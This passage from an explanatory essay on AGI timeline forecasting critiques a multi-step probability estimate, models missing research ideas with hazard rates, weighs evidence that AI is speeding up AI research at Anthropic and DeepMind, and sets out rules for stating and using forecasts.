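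A critic objected that the 60% for the first step was unclear, because it could be the chance of algorithms that could produce AGI with unlimited time and computing power, or of algorithms that would work in practice. Sanders replied that it was the chance of having algorithms by 2043 that could learn nearly any human task with *realistic* amounts of time and computing power. This clarifies the first step but makes the second look partly redundant. If the first step already includes learning in a realistic time, the second should have a probability well above 40%. Setting it to 100% would raise the final estimate from 0.4% to 1.0%.

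The critic also thought the argument required too many things to go right separately. Suppose five independent quantities are each spread symmetrically around their average. Each has a 50% chance of being above average, and so does their sum, but multiplying the five chances gives only 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they multiply conditional probabilities, which take account of earlier successes. They also say they chose general steps to leave room for different routes to AGI.

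The first reply is correct for steps that are necessary. It doesn't help if a large success at one step can make up for failure at another, as a very high value can in the sum. For example, very efficient algorithms might make a huge expansion of chip production unnecessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly allow for this, since their estimates for running costs and chip production include a wide range of possible computing needs.

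Their conclusion hardly depends on the 60% for finding the algorithms. Raising it to 100% would bring the product to only 0.67%. The low estimate comes mostly from the later steps, especially the 16% for running costs.

### A forecast with the missing ideas in view

A forecaster can instead start from a 50–50 split between present methods and new ideas, as Hassabis did, and then ask how many ideas are missing and how quickly researchers find them. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is

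- a 50% chance that AGI needs no new idea, in which case it has a 60% chance of arriving within five years;
- a 25% chance that it needs one new idea;
- a 25% chance that it needs two, and that researchers can't find the second until they have the first.

Let λ be the hazard rate per year for each idea. The chance of finding one idea within five years is

1 − e^(−5λ)

To find the chance of two in sequence, we subtract the chance of finding none, e^(−5λ), and the chance of finding exactly one, 5λe^(−5λ):

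1 − e^(−5λ)(1 + 5λ)

The table compares a rate of 0.10 with a rate of 0.30.

| What AGI needs | Weight | Chance in five years, λ = 0.10 | Chance in five years, λ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new idea | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| One new idea | 25% | 39% | 78% |
| Two in sequence | 25% | 9% | 44% |
| Overall | 100% | 42% | 60% |

At the lower rate, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.393 + 0.25 × 0.090 = 0.42. Two forecasters who agree about everything except how fast researchers find ideas would therefore differ by 18 percentage points. The total can only range from 30%, if researchers never find new ideas, to 80%, if they find them at once.

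The calculation simplifies by assuming that AGI arrives as soon as researchers find the last idea. Developers would still have to test the idea, adapt it to large models and train one. If this takes two years, researchers must find the last idea within three years to meet the five-year deadline, and the totals fall from 42% to 37% and from 60% to 51%.

With the same numbers, five years without AGI should lower a forecaster's probability that it needs no new idea from 50% to 35% if λ = 0.10, but hardly change it if λ = 0.30. With the higher λ, AGI was about as likely to arrive within those five years whether or not it needed new ideas. So a forecaster who expects researchers to find ideas quickly can't treat a delay as strong evidence that AGI needs them.

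### When AI does the research

AI now does some of the research, which could raise the hazard rate. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models.

The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude had finished 26% of the work instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, the whole would have taken 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times (1/0.74). The true figure could be lower, because Claude's work takes time and people have to check it. It could be higher if Claude helps with the other 74% or runs useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

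In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and the lab credited one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

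Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded more impressed in an interview published on 29 November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026). His remark is more recent than the measured index but weaker evidence. The two companies also measured different things, so Anthropic's 26% and DeepMind's steady index could both be accurate.

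METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic more directly. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up, and tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of it.

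Outsiders can't fully check this result. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

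Suppose researchers found new ideas at a rate of 0.10 a year before they began using AI. If AI hasn't made them any faster, as DeepMind's October report might suggest, the five-year forecast stays at 42%. If the rate has doubled, the forecast rises to 52%, and if it has tripled, to 60%.

But METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, and AI may help much less with finding new ideas. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, models used computing power more efficiently than experts, but none of the models' solutions was classed as invented. A forecaster who thinks AI speeds up only the development of known methods should keep λ the same and raise the 60% probability for the case in which AGI needs no new idea. If that development goes twice as fast, five years will produce what would have been ten years' progress. With a constant hazard rate, the 60% becomes 1 − 0.4² = 84%, and the overall forecast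 rises to 54%, slightly higher than if λ had doubled. The forecaster can therefore expect AGI sooner without believing that AI is good at inventing things.

METR's report led forecasters at the AI Futures Project to shorten their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they take the report to mean that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the report, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

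### Rules for writing the forecast

A forecaster can't describe how a missing idea works, so they should name its effect or the problem it would solve. The "fundamental algorithmic improvements" in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' first step are too vague for this, as the dispute about the 60% shows. Their limit of $25 an hour is much better because people could check it. The Automated Coder falls between the two. It is AI that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using, but no company is likely to face exactly that choice, so people may disagree about whether the milestone has been reached.

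In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland points out that a more specific forecast is less likely to be right but can still be valuable. A forecaster can therefore publish both a vague forecast and a specific one. For example, they might give a 40% chance that by 2030 some AI system will learn a new office job as quickly as a person, and a 10% chance that it will do so by updating its own parameters every day.

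The forecast also needs a catch-all for whatever the model leaves out. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly for unknown factors. Both adjustments made the forecasts later, but the surprise in November was faster progress than the model had suggested. Kokotajlo's adjustment in December 2025 looks better in this respect, because he kept his median but gave more probability to both very early and very late dates.

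A small catch-all can make a large difference when a surprise comes. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 4% chance of some rapid speed-up. The forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the speed-up has a 30% chance. The overall forecast is

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.6%

This is only slightly higher than the model's figure, but if the speed-up happens, the probability that the model is badly wrong rises from 10% to 3/6.6, or about 45%. Without the catch-all, the forecaster would have no reason to question the model.

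Forecasters who split a possibility into specific cases should check that the probabilities of those cases don't add up to more than the probability of the whole, especially since people tend to give a possibility more weight when it is split up. In the example above, the chance that AGI needs exactly one new idea is 25%. Someone who then gives 20% to continual learning being that one idea, and 15% to learning from less data, has given them 35% in total. They must lower these figures or raise the 25%, and should leave some probability for ideas that nobody has named.

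Counting effort as well as years matters more when AI does research. Suppose the annual rate λ starts at 0.10 and doubles every year as research speeds up. Over five years, the rates are 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80 and 1.60. Their sum is 3.1, equal to 31 years at the original rate, which raises the five-year forecast from 42% to 74%. But if the productivity of each unit of research also halves every year because ideas get harder to find, λ stays at 0.10 and the forecast returns to 42%. The rule is hard to apply because the value of a unit of effort changes. Hours of work, for example, would have been a very poor guide to OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026.

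The last rule is to publish a range of hazard rates, because past breakthroughs rarely determine the rate precisely. The trend in time horizons seems to have changed once between 2019 and 2025, because of reasoning models. One event in six years suggests a rate of about 0.17 a year, but the 95% confidence interval for a constant rate runs from 0.004 to 0.93. Across that interval, the chance of another such change within three years ranges from about 1% to 94%. Forecasters can use other evidence to narrow the range, but publishing a single rate would hide how much the forecast depends on their judgement.

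### Are point estimates worth giving?

A single date is a poor summary of what most forecasters believe. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for AGI was mid-2032, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. People who hear only "2032" are likely to assume the forecast could be off by a year or two. They may also conclude that it was wrong if 2032 passes without AGI, even though a median leaves a 50% chance of a later date.

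Forecast dates also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028, after three months. Forecasters also differ in how they respond to evidence. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) covers several people who revised their timelines after METR's report, but notes that many sceptics remain.

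Some critics would refuse to give any numbers, since the inputs are largely guesses. The AI Futures Project admits that only some of its model's inputs come from data, and doesn't think anyone should trust the model completely. It replies that people who don't use a model still rely on guesses, but keep them in their heads, where nobody can examine them. With an explicit model, readers can replace an input they disagree with and see how much the forecast changes. This is a good reason to publish the model, though publishing it doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

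A better reason for using numbers is that people must make decisions before they know the answer. Suppose a funder can support either a quick project worth 1 unit of benefit or a five-year project worth 2 units, but only if AGI hasn't arrived by the end. If the chance of AGI within five years is 42%, the slow project is better because its expected value is 2 × 0.58 = 1.16. At 60%, that value falls to 2 × 0.40 = 0.80, so the funder should choose the quick project.

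If the slow project were worth 3 units, its expected value would be 1.74 or 1.20, depending on the hazard rate. The funder should choose it in either case and wouldn't need a point estimate. When it is worth only 2 units, the better choice depends on the hazard rate, so the funder has to decide how likely each rate is. Weighting them equally gives a 51% chance of AGI and a very slight preference for the quick project. A funder who refuses to give a probability still has to pick a project, and picking the slow one makes sense only if the chance of AGI within five years is below 50%.
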